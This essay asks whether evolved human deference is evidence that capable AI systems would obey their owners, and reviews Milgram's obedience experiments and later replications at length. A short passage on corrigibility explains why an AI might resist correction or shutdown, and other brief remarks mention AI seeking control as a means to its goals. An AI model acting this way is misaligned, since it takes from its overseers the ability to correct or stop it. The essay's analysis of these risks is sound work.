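# Evolved human deference to authority, and whether AI systems lack it

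## The comparison between human subordinates and AI

Deference to authority means doing what someone else decides, even when one's own judgement differs. Skilled people routinely defer to superiors who understand the work less well than they do, as surgeons do to hospital managers and generals to elected politicians. One explanation is that humans evolved tendencies to submit, follow leaders and want approval, and that institutions build on these tendencies. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems more capable than their owners would keep taking orders from them.

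The career of William C. Patrick III shows the human side of the comparison. Patrick, a microbiologist, ran product development at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the research laboratory of a weapons complex under the Army Chemical Corps (Tucker and Mahan, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, 2009). He had reason to think the work had succeeded. In 1965, near Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, a low-flying plane sprayed a thirty-two-mile line of tularemia bacteria towards barges of caged monkeys. The bacteria stayed infectious for sixty miles. About half the monkeys fell ill, and most of those died. In *The Living Weapon*, a 2007 television documentary, Patrick says that the field tests proved biological warfare feasible "beyond any shadow of a doubt".

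President Richard Nixon's advisers thought less of the weapons, which had a short shelf life, depended on the weather and might get out of control. Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969, and Patrick moved to defensive work at the same base, where he stayed until 1986. It was "not an easy transition", he said, according to his obituary in City Journal. He rightly doubted that the Russians had given up their own programme, as the Soviet Union was secretly running the largest one in the world. He spent years warning officials and journalists about germ weapons.

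Patrick knew far more than Nixon about how to make these weapons. But Nixon had other advice on whether the country should own them, including a brief by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who argued that they added nothing to what nuclear weapons already provided and were easier for poor countries to make. Much everyday deference is similar. The specialist knows more about the technical work, but the superior is responsible for a wider range of concerns, so the superior is not clearly the worse judge of the decision.

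### From staff to machines

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared AI to human staff in posts that Futurism reported. He wrote that political, business and military leaders often have staff smarter than themselves, so he asked why anyone should feel threatened by leading smarter machines. At Nvidia's GTC conference, he again described people as the bosses of a superintelligent staff, according to Entrepreneur.

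Cases like Patrick's show that a very able person can be willing to take orders. The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes the general point in Windows on Theory's *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025): intelligence and obedience are independent, and he expects developers to be able to train obedient systems at any level of intelligence. LeCun's comparison is meant to reassure, which takes more than showing that the combination is possible. AI systems would also need to have whatever keeps human staff in line, or something that does the same job.

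The opposing argument attacks that step. In five premises, the last of which is its conclusion, it runs:

1. Able subordinates regularly defer to superiors less able than themselves.
2. They do so partly because of evolved dispositions.
3. An AI system that people train lacks these dispositions, because natural selection never acted on it.
4. What the system copies from human text is no substitute for them.
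5. Human deference is therefore weak evidence about how a very capable AI would behave.

This argument is about evidence and does not predict that AI will rebel. Someone could accept it and still expect AI to be obedient because, like Barak, they think training can make it so. But they could no longer cite the obedience of clever staff as a reason.

Critics dispute each of the first four premises, or at least how much it proves. Premise 1, that abler people defer, seems to conflict with a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes him telling a conference that a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have" of a more intelligent thing under the control of a less intelligent one. LeCun's generals and advisers would seem to be counterexamples to Hinton's claim.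 Perhaps Hinton has a much larger gap in mind, since a president and his microbiologist are nearly equal in intelligence compared with a mother and her infant. If so, the question is whether deference across small gaps is any guide to deference across large ones. A reply to LeCun on LessWrong, *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, raises a different doubt, that the deference may not last, since dictators often start out as capable staff members with no visible wish to dominate.

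The human sciences have not reached agreement on premise 2, the evolutionary one. In *The Perils of Obedience*, the psychologist Stanley Milgram described experiments in which most volunteers obeyed orders to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. He called obedience "a deeply ingrained behavior tendency" in many people, but upbringing can ingrain a tendency as well as evolution can. LeCun went further and wrote that evolution had hardwired humans for dominance (rank gained through force, threat or fear) or for submission. When readers objected that such claims had once been used to justify slavery, he answered that he did not believe in any "natural hierarchical structure". Patrick also had a salary, a career and a legal system around him, any of which might explain his conduct without any appeal to evolution.

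Premise 3 starts from a fact that both camps use, which is that AI did not evolve as primates did. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, which accompanied it in primate history. But the same reasoning implies that AI has no inherited drive to submit either, so LeCun's reassurance depends on engineers supplying one. In August 2025, as The Decoder reported, he suggested building in goals and guardrails, including subservience to humans and empathy, as a machine equivalent of instincts. An earlier design of his, quoted in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, included social drives such as finding people's praise rewarding. Hinton also wants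 builders to imitate evolution. In TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, he says that a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying and gets "lots of rewards for being nice to the baby".

Premise 3 could hold for existing systems and fail for systems that somebody builds later. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to learn about AI safety, is doubtful about the second possibility. He argues in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that nobody yet knows how to write the relevant human drive into an AI, and that competition may discourage companies from trying. Even an AI with no drive to dominate might seek control as a means to some other goal. One commenter on the LessWrong reply to LeCun compares this to the way people effectively poison the ants in their kitchens without having an instinct to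 do so.

On premise 4, Byrnes notes that today's language models imitate people and show some of the behavior he attributes in humans to Approval Reward, his name for a proposed innate drive that makes real or imagined approval rewarding. Many people find this hopeful, but pessimists reply that the imitation is fake, brittle or unstable, and will break down as models grow more powerful. Byrnes takes no side ("Beats me"), partly because he does not expect language models to lead to human-level general AI.

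The comparison also depends on how large a part is meant by "partly" in premise 2. If able staff stay obedient mainly because of evolved dispositions, we can learn little from the human record about machines that lack them. If they do so mainly because of pay, law and the ordinary advantages of working in an organisation, some of the lesson might transfer, provided an AI had anything to gain or lose by them.

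### Deference, obedience, conformity and legitimate authority

Several of these disputes depend on the differences between deference, obedience and conformity, which everyday speech treats as near synonyms. A junior doctor shows deference when she would have chosen one antibiotic but prescribes another because her consultant prefers it. She lets his decision settle what she does, even if nobody has given her an order. Obedience is narrower, and means doing what someone of higher standing tells one to do, as when a private digs a trench on a sergeant's command. Conformity is matching the behaviour or stated opinion of a group that has given no order, as when a new employee starts wearing a jacket because everyone else in the office wears one, even if nobody there notices.

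A person or body has legitimate authority when others see them as entitled to give orders in a given setting. Drivers stop when a police officer directing traffic raises her hand, but her authority would not extend to telling them to lend her money. The limits of the setting matter as much as the rank, and people can be wrong about both, for example when they follow the instructions of a confident stranger in a high-visibility vest.

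Obedience and deference overlap. When Patrick changed his work, he obeyed a legitimate authority and, to the extent that he still had doubts, also deferred to it. A private who was about to dig the trench anyway has obeyed, but his digging does not show whether he would have yielded if he had disagreed. An observer can confidently identify deference only when the subordinate's judgement differs from the authority's. Likewise, an AI that does as its owner asks when it has no reason to do otherwise has not yet shown that it defers.

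Barak wants obedient AI, but he thinks that "disobedient employees" have been essential to protecting humanity. He names Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Barak fears what governments could do with an endless supply of agents who would never act as Petrov did.

### Evolved dispositions and innate drives

An evolved disposition is a tendency that natural selection favoured and that develops reliably in members of the species. An innate drive is more specific. It makes the brain find something rewarding or unpleasant without learning, as a hungry animal finds food rewarding and pain unpleasant. Byrnes thinks the human brain contains dozens of such drives. A drive can be the mechanism behind a disposition. For example, a mother's distress at crying may be behind her readiness to feed a child at night. A disposition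 can also work without a dedicated reward, for instance by making some lessons easier to learn than others.

Researchers cannot observe selection acting on human ancestors, so they infer it from indirect evidence. Four kinds matter most for deference, and each can be misleading.

- **It appears early in life.** The less time a child has had to learn a behaviour, the less likely it is that learning explains it all. Infants do learn fast, though, and a few months of experience is a lot.
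- **It occurs across cultures.** A tendency found in societies with little contact is unlikely to be a local custom. But different societies can also hit on the same answer to the same problem. People nearly everywhere cook with pots, and no one supposes there is an instinct for pots.
- **It has counterparts in other species.** Similar behaviour in related animals suggests a common inheritance, or at least that selection can produce such a thing. LeCun has cited chimpanzees, baboons and wolves as social animals with drives to dominate, and orangutans, which he calls clever but not social, as animals without them.
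- **It has a plausible function.** There should be some account of how the tendency helped its bearers to survive or reproduce. This is the easiest sign to satisfy, because an ingenious writer can think of a use for almost anything.

A tendency with all four has a good claim to be evolved, while a plausible function alone counts for very little.

Finding an evolved cause does not rule out a learned one. Children everywhere learn language so easily that they seem prepared for it, but which language they learn depends entirely on who talks to them. Deference could work the same way. Evolution might have given people a readiness to follow certain kinds of people, while their society teaches them to follow someone in a white coat or a general's uniform. Byrnes's proposal has this structure, combining an inborn wish for approval with a learned sense of what other people approve of. Premise 2 therefore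 requires only that evolution be partly responsible for human deference.

### Reward functions, language models and corrigibility

A reward function is the rule that scores an agent's behaviour during learning, and the learning procedure adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In the usual formulation, the agent learns to maximise the average value of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the score at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later scores count. Byrnes treats the brain's innate drives as a reward function in this sense. What an agent learns can differ from what its trainer hoped to teach. Byrnes gives the example of a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button on noticing that it has followed the rules. He expects the robot to acquire a desire to be noticed following the rules rather than respect for them.

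Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next piece of text in a very large body of human writing and is adjusted slightly whenever its prediction is off. It becomes good at continuing text as people would, including text in which people give orders, take them and argue back. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the model to behave as they want, using examples of good answers and reward functions that score its attempts, often based on human ratings. Premise 4 concerns what a model can gain from imitation. Reward matters to premise 3 because it is one way developers might instil a disposition that the model did not get from evolution.

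Corrigibility is an AI system's readiness to let people correct it, change it or shut it down. It differs from obedience, since a corrigible system might decline to help with a crime and still leave its off switch alone, while a system that carried out every task to the letter might resist being interrupted. Byrnes explains why many researchers expect AI systems to resist correction by default. An agent that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep that goal until the disease is cured, so a person who proposes to change its goals is an obstacle. Most people are less protective of their own aims, and often think it normal, even admirable, to change their minds when others object. Byrnes attributes this to their concern for approval.

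## What the obedience experiments found

Stanley Milgram's experiments are the usual evidence that ordinary people will carry out orders against their own judgement. He ran them from August 1961 to May 1962, mostly at Yale University, with 780 participants in 23 versions. Textbooks tend to lead with a version in which about two-thirds of participants obeyed to the end. In other versions, the share who did so ranged from almost none to almost all.

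### The procedure

Milgram advertised in a newspaper and by post for volunteers for a study of memory and learning. For the first experiment, described in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), he recruited forty men aged 20 to 50 from New Haven and the surrounding towns. They included postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers. Each received $4.50 and was told the money was his for turning up, whatever happened afterwards.

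Each volunteer met two other men at the laboratory, both of whom worked for Milgram. A biology teacher in a grey technician's coat played the experimenter and was impassive and somewhat stern. A mild-mannered accountant of 47 played a second volunteer. The experimenter told them that scientists knew very little about how punishment affects learning, so one of them would be the teacher and the other the learner. The volunteer and the accountant drew slips of paper from a hat for the roles. Both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so the real volunteer always got that role.

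In the next room, the experimenter strapped the learner into a chair and attached an electrode to his wrist, with paste "to avoid blisters and burns". When the learner asked about the shocks, the experimenter said they could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage.

The teacher then sat down at a shock generator with a row of 30 switches, which went from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The machine never shocked the learner, but to make it convincing, the experimenter gave the teacher a real 45-volt shock on the wrist.

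The teacher read out pairs of words and tested the learner on them. The learner answered by pressing one of four buttons and followed a schedule of about three wrong answers for every right one. For each mistake, the teacher had to announce the voltage and give a shock, moving up one switch each time.

In the first experiment, the learner did not protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering questions. He pounded again after 315 volts and then fell silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat a missing answer as a wrong one. In most later versions, the learner protested much sooner, and in words. According to *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024), in the version that became Milgram's standard, the learner mentioned a mild heart condition before the start. Teachers then heard a tape recording of him complaining of heart trouble at 150 volts,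 refusing to continue at 300 and screaming after that. He went silent after 345 volts.

When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter answered with up to four set phrases, or prods, in this order:

1. "Please continue", or "Please go on".
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

If the teacher still refused after the experimenter's fourth prod, the session ended. Milgram scored teachers by the highest shock they gave, and counted as obedient only those who went to 450 volts.

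### The baseline and the variations

In the first experiment, 26 of the 40 men continued to the highest shock. Milgram had asked fourteen Yale psychology students to predict the result, and the most pessimistic guessed 3 in 100. A group of psychiatrists expected about one in a thousand. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, when the learner began pounding on the wall. Five men stopped there, four gave one more shock and then refused, and five others stopped between 330 and 375 volts.

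Few of the participants who obeyed did so calmly. Milgram reported that participants commonly sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen laughed nervously, which in three cases became an uncontrollable fit. One businessman arrived smiling and was close to collapse within twenty minutes, muttering that he wanted it to stop, but he obeyed to the end. Milgram also ran the experiment on 43 unpaid Yale undergraduates and got very similar results.

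Milgram then changed one feature of the experiment after another. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) collected the results of all the versions and checked them against his handwritten data sheets. This table shows the main results.

| What happened in this version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, only pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in another room, protests aloud | 25 of 40 |
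| Learner in the same room as the teacher | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves, with a telephone number | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves a fellow volunteer in charge | 11 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers press him to go on | 29 of 40 |
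| Another teacher gives the shocks, participant only reads the words | 37 of 40 |
| Teacher chooses the shock level himself | 1 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about stopping | 4 of 20 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Shabby office in Bridgeport instead of Yale | 19 of 40 |
| All the teachers are women | 26 of 40 |
| 21 versions together | 323 of 740 (43.6%) |

When teachers could choose the level themselves, only one in forty used the top switch, so a wish to hurt the learner does not explain the high obedience rates. In another of Milgram's versions, the experimenter called for a stop while the learner urged the teacher to go on, and all 20 teachers stopped.

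With only 40 people, a result of 26 going to the end has a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 78%, so the gap between Yale and Bridgeport could easily be chance. To get a larger sample, Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 versions of the experiment and used logistic regression to estimate the separate effect of each feature on whether people went to the end. Eight of the fourteen features made a reliable difference, and the strongest was whether the experimenter gave explicit directions to raise the shocks. In the three versions without such directions, 12 of 100 people reached 450 volts, compared with 49% in the other versions. The status of the building made no reliable difference.

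The experiments gave mixed evidence on whether people obey more when the authority is legitimate. Textbooks often cite a version in which a fellow volunteer suggested the shock levels and only 4 of 20 obeyed, but in that version the experimenter had left the levels to the teachers' discretion. When he put the fellow volunteer in charge, 11 of 20 continued to the end. In the regression, which controlled for other features, obedience was somewhat higher when a peer was in charge. Haslam and colleagues suspect that this last result is unreliable, but think earlier writers may have overstated the importance of legitimacy.

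The 43.6% average depends on which versions Milgram chose to run. More versions with rebellious colleagues would have lowered it, and more with someone else at the switches would have raised it. Russell, who has worked on Milgram's archive, describes how Milgram adjusted the baseline procedure in pilot studies because he thought a high obedience rate would attract attention. In one late pilot the teacher could neither see nor hear the learner, and nearly everyone went to the end. That left no room to measure differences, so Milgram added the pounding on the wall to lower the rate a little. He also omitted the version with friends and relatives, where only 15% obeyed, from his 1974 book. Russell thinks he feared the reaction of ethical critics, since three of the twenty pairs were members of the same family.

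### Replications that stop at 150 volts

Nobody now repeats Milgram's whole procedure, mainly because of the distress he recorded. Russell adds that about the first 600 participants left without learning that the shocks were fake. Elms (2009), Milgram's former research assistant, wrote that ethics boards had discouraged or prevented other researchers from repeating the experiments.

*Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) describes a partial replication in which researchers stop everyone at 150 volts and estimate how many would have gone to the end. In Milgram's standard version, the learner first protested in words at 150 volts. Of the 40 participants, 33 continued past that point, and 26 of those 33 (79%) went to the end.

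Burger ran his replication in 2006 with seventy adults. As Uzelac and Yang recount in *Obedience to Authority*, he screened out people who might react badly and told the rest several times that they could leave and keep their payment. He cut the sample shock to 15 volts and had a clinical psychologist play the experimenter, with instructions to end the session at any sign of too much stress. Seventy percent were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's participants, a difference that was not statistically significant. If those willing to continue had later dropped out at the same rate as Milgram's participants, about 55% of all participants would have reached 450 volts.

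Burger also had some participants watch another teacher refuse. These participants obeyed about as often as those who saw no refusal, although refusals by colleagues had cut obedience in Milgram's experiment to 4 of 40 participants. The findings may not conflict, since Milgram had two colleagues refuse and his sessions could go on much longer.

A Polish group has used Burger's shortened procedure several times. Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues (2017), in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, varied the sex of both the participant and the learner. Of 80 people, 90% pressed all ten switches up to 150 volts, according to PsyBlog's *The Most Controversial Psych Study Is Repeated*. Participants were three times as likely to withdraw when the learner was a woman, but only eight people withdrew, too few to show whether the difference was real. Petrova (2026), in *Female leaders command equal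 obedience in a modern replication*, reports a later experiment by the group, also with 80 people, in which 88% fully obeyed a female professor and 90% a male one.

The "teachers" in Milgram's experiments did hardly any teaching. They mostly acted as examiners, testing the learner and punishing his mistakes. Grzyb and Doliński (2025) tested the effect of this neglected detail in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*. They thought people who had really taught the learner would feel partly responsible for his errors, and so be less willing to shock him for them.

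The researchers assigned 40 people to be examiners and 40 to be teachers. Examiners waited while the learner studied eight pairs of syllables alone. Teachers spent about eight minutes practising the pairs with him until he made no mistakes. Both groups then followed the same shortened procedure. Of the 40 examiners, 36 (90%) pressed all ten switches, as did 31 of the 40 teachers (77.5%).

That difference was not significant (p = 0.130). The odds of refusing were 2.6 times as high among teachers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 9.32, so the effect could be large or absent. Grzyb and Doliński also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favoured no difference by about 7 to 1 for the number of people who finished and 2.3 to 1 for the last switch participants pressed, and the researchers called the results inconclusive. Teachers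 needed slightly more prods than examiners (a median of 0.5 against 0, p = 0.025). Grzyb and Doliński think this suggests that teachers would have rebelled more often at higher voltages, because the people who quit Milgram's sessions had usually needed prodding beforehand. That is a reasonable guess, but their experiment stopped too early to test it.

All the modern versions have the same gap, because an experiment that stops at 150 volts can't show what participants would do when the learner screams, refuses to answer or goes silent. Researchers have to estimate that from the points at which Americans dropped out in the early 1960s. HealthDay's *Researcher finds most will inflict pain on others if prodded* quoted Elms as saying that absolute levels of obedience in 150-volt and 450-volt designs are not directly comparable. He still thought the short procedure useful for studying what raises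 or lowers obedience. But when about nine in ten people finish it, there is little room to detect an increase.

The Polish 90% is also not directly comparable with the earlier figures, because Grzyb and Doliński, for ethical reasons, removed the learner's final cry to be let go. Their participants heard increasingly loud cries of pain, but not the demand that made 150 volts so important in Milgram's standard version. Pressing the tenth switch was easier for them than going past 150 volts was for Burger's participants, so the difference between 90% and 82.5% does not show that people have become more obedient.

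### Whether participants believed in the shocks

Orne and Holland argued in 1968 that Milgram's participants must have sensed that Yale would not let a volunteer come to serious harm. If so, participants could press every switch with a fairly clear conscience, and the experiment would be weak evidence of whether people obey terrible orders.

Archival evidence has strengthened this objection. Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, compared how firmly participants believed the shocks were real with how far they went, but Milgram never published the result. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues analyzed it in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2019). In 18 of the 23 variations, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who did not. If belief made no difference, a split at least that lopsided in either direction would occur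 only about once in a hundred times. In an earlier study of 91 recorded conversations held immediately after the sessions, Hollander and Turowetz found that most of the obedient participants justified continuing by saying that the learner was not really being harmed (PsyPost, *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims*, 2019).

Milgram's defenders first cite participants' reports suggesting that they believed the shocks were real. In the first experiment, participants rated the pain of the last shocks at an average of 13.42 on a 14-point scale. Milgram later calculated that 80.1% of participants had believed the shocks were "fully" or "probably" real. One man later checked the newspaper obituaries in case he had helped to kill the learner.

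The two sides' figures are compatible, because participants who thought the shocks were probably real count among the 80.1% but not among those who fully believed. Participants described their beliefs only after the session, when those who had gone to 450 volts had a motive to remember having doubts and those who had refused had a motive to remember being sure the shocks were real.

The trembling and sweating are hard to fake, but they do not prove that participants believed the shocks were real either. People can find it very unpleasant to hurt someone they know is not real. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) repeated the set-up in virtual reality with a computer-generated learner. Participants knew that nobody was receiving shocks, yet those who could see and hear the learner had a stronger emotional reaction than those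 who communicated with her by text.

Russell offers a different reply, based on work with a colleague named Gregory. They argue that the experiment does not depend on participants being certain that the shocks were real. A wall separated the teacher from the learner, so even a sceptic could not be sure that the shocks were fake, and one who carried on was risking another man's safety. Some sceptics refused for this reason. In the version with friends and relatives, one man told the experimenter that he did not believe in the shocks. When the experimenter suggested that he might as well finish, he answered "I can't take that chance".

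This reply works as a moral judgement on the participants, but it does not fully defend the experiment as a measure of deference. Someone who is sure he is torturing a stranger, and presses the switch because a scientist tells him to, has let the scientist's decision override his own. Someone who thinks the scientist must have made it safe is trusting the scientist about a fact, as a patient trusts a surgeon, and may have no strong judgement of his own to override. Milgram's totals include both kinds of people, and the findings of Perry and her colleagues suggest that trusting participants made up a larger share of those who obeyed than of those who refused.

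### What happened to the rules

Critics have also found that the sessions were less uniform than Milgram's published account. The experimenter added prods of his own, used the official ones out of order, and in one session left the room, supposedly to ask whether the learner was willing to go on. According to Russell, he kept to the script quite strictly in the early versions and strayed further from it over time. In the version with women, he pressed one participant to continue 26 times. Men and women had the same obedience rate, 26 of 40 participants, but they may not have been equally obedient, since the women may have faced more pressure. Russell argues that the basic result does not depend on one man's improvising, because other researchers have repeated the experiment many times and typically found similarly high rates.

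Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* that the participants also broke the rules. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 complete recordings from four versions of the experiment close to the baseline. For each shock, the teacher was supposed to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Kaposi and Sumeghy counted a violation whenever a teacher skipped a step or did it in a way that made it pointless.

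None of the fully obedient participants followed the whole procedure. On average they broke the rules in 48.4% of their shock sequences, but they always pressed the switch. Their most frequent violation was reading the next question while the learner was screaming, so he could not hear it. Participants who eventually quit broke the rules in 30.6% of the sequences they completed, and several made no mistakes before they refused.

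Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the memory study had collapsed, leaving only unauthorised violence, and that the experimenter encouraged this by rarely correcting anyone. They think participants were trapped in a situation with no clear rules, and doubt whether they were willingly obeying.

The comparison may exaggerate the difference between people who quit and people who continued. Violations were rare in the quiet early part of a session, rose sharply when the protests grew louder, and stayed high after the learner went silent. People who quit missed some or all of the later part, so their average violation rate would be lower even if they had behaved like the others up to that point. Kaposi and Sumeghy also acknowledge that they cannot tell from recordings why people broke the rules. A teacher who talks over a scream may be frightened, rushing to finish, or trying not to hear.

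Whatever the reason, the recordings show that participants scored as "fully obedient" ignored many of the experimenter's instructions. Milgram's score counts the switches they pressed, not how closely they followed instructions.

### Why a high rate does not show an evolved cause

Milgram's experiments measured whether adult volunteers would keep pressing switches during a session of less than an hour, in an unfamiliar setting, at the request of a scientist they did not know. The experiments rule out some explanations for why they obeyed. Milgram pointed out that the experimenter could not punish anyone and that participants lost nothing by refusing. Unlike Patrick, the germ-weapons scientist, they had no salary or career to protect, so some of their readiness to obey must have existed before the experiment.

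That readiness could have been learned. The first participants were between 20 and 50 years old and had spent years doing what teachers and employers told them. Milgram's own explanations for the high rate include many things that people learn from society, such as Yale's reputation, respect for science, the obligation that comes with volunteering, and uncertainty about what a psychologist may ask of people. The 65% rate doesn't show that the readiness is inherited, since all forty men could read the word list and people have to learn to read.

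The variations do not settle the matter either. Obedience ranged from 1 in 40 participants to 37 in 40 depending on the arrangements. This is evidence against a fixed instinct to obey, but not against an evolved tendency that depends on circumstances, as many do. People everywhere get hungry, for example, but how much they eat varies with the food and the company. A disposition to follow someone who is present, confident and clear about what he wants would produce large changes in obedience when Milgram sent the experimenter out of the room or brought in a second one who disagreed.

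These experiments bear on only one of the usual signs that a tendency has evolved, its presence across cultures. They are weak evidence even for that, because Americans and Poles both grow up with schools, universities and professors. The experiments tested adults, so they don't show how early in life obedience appears, and they did not test other species. *Manufacturing Pessimism* accepts that the studies show situations influence people, but objects that psychologists turned them into a settled verdict on human nature.

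The experiments also only partly match the case of a subordinate who is more able than the person giving the orders. Participants had good reason to think that the experimenter knew more about electric shocks and learning than they did. Milgram came closest to removing that advantage when he put an apparent fellow volunteer in charge, and 11 of 20 people obeyed. But the experimenter had still set up the task and chosen the deputy. Milgram never tested whether people would obey someone they knew to be less competent than themselves.

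The obedience rate in Milgram's laboratory cannot show whether evolution prepared humans to obey or whether schools, workplaces and armies train them to, because a high rate would be expected in either case.

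## Competing explanations of why people obeyed

In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram argued that people obey partly because they evolved a tendency to do so and partly because families, schools and employers teach them to. Other researchers have since offered explanations that require no tendency to obey.

### Milgram's evolutionary argument

Milgram argued that organised groups cope better with physical dangers, competing species and quarrels among their own members. A disciplined militia has the advantage over a crowd, and a wolf pack is more stable when each wolf accepts its place in the feeding order. Groups can organise this way only if their members can obey, so he concluded that evolution had bred this capacity into humans. He rejected the idea of a simple instinct and compared obedience to language, which also needs both inborn mental structures and other people to learn from.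 He called the relative influence of the two "a moot point".

Milgram then used cybernetics, the science of control and regulation, to consider what must change inside a creature when it joins a hierarchy. He imagined automata designed to live alone and find their own food. If they shared a territory, they would destroy one another unless each had an inhibitor that stopped it from attacking its own kind. Milgram thought that conscience was this inhibitor in humans. But if the automata are to act together under a coordinator, each must give up some control over itself so that its inhibitor doesn't interfere much with the coordinator's instructions.

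Milgram used the example of electric trams to explain why people must hand over control when they join an organisation if they are to benefit from it. Five cars whose governors all brake at 50 miles an hour can travel at 50 when coupled together. If the governors brake at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the coupled train can go no faster than 10. People's judgements vary in the same way, and Milgram argued that a group which does only what all its members accept will do worse than an average member acting alone.

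Since people also act for themselves, they need two modes and a way to switch between them. Milgram called the subordinate mode the agentic state, in which a person sees himself as an agent carrying out someone else's wishes. He feels responsible to the authority, but not for what the authority tells him to do. His conscience still checks his own impulses but no longer checks the orders he receives. Milgram believed the shift must correspond to some change in the brain, though he admitted that nobody had the technical skill to find it.

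His formula for the outcome has three quantities:

- People obey when B > s − r.
- People disobey when B < s − r.

B stands for the binding factors that keep a participant in the situation, such as politeness, his promise to help and the awkwardness of stopping. The strain, s, comes from the learner's cries, the participant's values and his fear of retaliation, among other things. The last term, r, is anything that relieves the strain without the participant breaking with the authority. Participants looked away, gave the briefest shocks they could, or stressed the right answer as they read out the choices. Milgram thought even protest could relieve strain, because a man who has stated his objection may feel better about pressing the next switch.

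The formula is convenient for sorting the experiments. Bringing the learner into the room increases s, and letting someone else press the switches reduces it. But Milgram could not measure B, s or r independently of what the participant did, so he could fit the formula to any result. The agentic state has a similar weakness. Milgram took calm obedience as a sign that a participant had fully entered it, and trembling as a sign that the participant had entered it only in part, as in "a light doze".

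### From useful to inherited

In the next chapter, Milgram argued that people learn to obey. A parent who tells a child not to hit smaller children is also implicitly telling the child to obey the parent. The rules vary but the demand for obedience is constant, so Milgram thought it became the stronger lesson. Schools then accustom children to an organisation in which even the teachers answer to a head. Modern societies also train people to respond to a stranger's uniform or title. Employers reward compliance with promotion, which pleases the employee and keeps the hierarchy staffed. By adulthood, Milgram wrote, people have absorbed the rule "do what the man in charge says" much as they absorb grammar. They also tend to feel that the person in charge knows more than they do, whether or not that is true.

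Learned obedience could explain the laboratory results by itself. Milgram gave two different reasons why conscience fails to check orders. In his chapter on evolution, he argued that any creature that can join a hierarchy must be designed this way. In his chapter on learning, he blamed the culture, which he said had failed almost entirely to teach people internal controls on actions that an authority commands.

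Milgram's inference that evolution supplied what hierarchies need is also weak, because people can learn to do what an organisation needs. In one of his examples, pilots cede control to the tower as they approach an airport. Airports could not work otherwise, but pilots learn this in training, and aeroplanes are far too recent for natural selection to have produced the behaviour.

Milgram relied mainly on the idea that groups died out if their members behaved in ways that hurt the group's survival. But natural selection usually acts more strongly on differences between individuals than on differences between groups. A follower who dies carrying out an order may help his group, but he leaves fewer descendants than a comrade who hung back. Competition between groups would have to be strong enough to outweigh that disadvantage, and Milgram did not discuss whether it was. He made a better argument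 in passing, when he noted that superiors can promote people, send them into danger or refuse them a marriage, so subordinates benefit from attending closely to what their superiors want. Because that benefit goes to the individual, natural selection could favour an inborn alertness to powerful people, though experience could also teach it.

Coordination also requires much less than the agentic state. The members of a war party can let one person decide when to attack and still refuse to kill prisoners. If they stop judging orders altogether, the group has no protection against a foolish leader. So the survival argument gives some support to the idea that people evolved to go along with a coordinator, but very little to the idea that they evolved to stop feeling responsible when they follow orders. Milgram's explanation of what happened at Yale would still work if people had no evolved disposition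 to obey, though the argument in his evolutionary chapter would not.

### Engaged followership

The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam think Milgram's participants were much less passive than he supposed. Their theory, engaged followership, is that people obey because they identify with the authority's cause. The Association for Psychological Science's *Not Obedience But Followership* includes extracts from an account they wrote with Joanne Smith. According to that account, the experimenter asked the participant to help advance science, while the learner appealed to him as a fellow member of the community. The participant continued if he was more committed to the science. Reicher, Haslam and Smith describe this as "the conscious endeavor of committed subjects".

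Their best evidence is that the fourth prod failed. Of the experimenter's four scripted prods, only the last, which told participants they had no choice, was plainly an order. In Burger's replication, it never kept anyone going. If people were in a state of submission, a direct order should have been the most effective prod.

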